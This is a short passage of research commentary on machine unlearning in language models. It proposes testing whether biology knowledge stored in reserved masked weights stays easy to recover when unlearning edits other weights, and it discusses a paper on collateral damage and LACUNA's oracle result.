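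The same models could also be used to test how damage relates to recovery, which *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* doesn't measure. In the most heavily masked model, most knowledge of biology should be in the reserved weights. If unlearning mainly changes other weights, that knowledge should remain easy to recover, even if the outputs and the damage to other subjects are the same as when the reserved weights are edited. The result from LACUNA's oracle is consistent with this, but its training objective may explain that result, so the test should use the same objective for both sets of weights.
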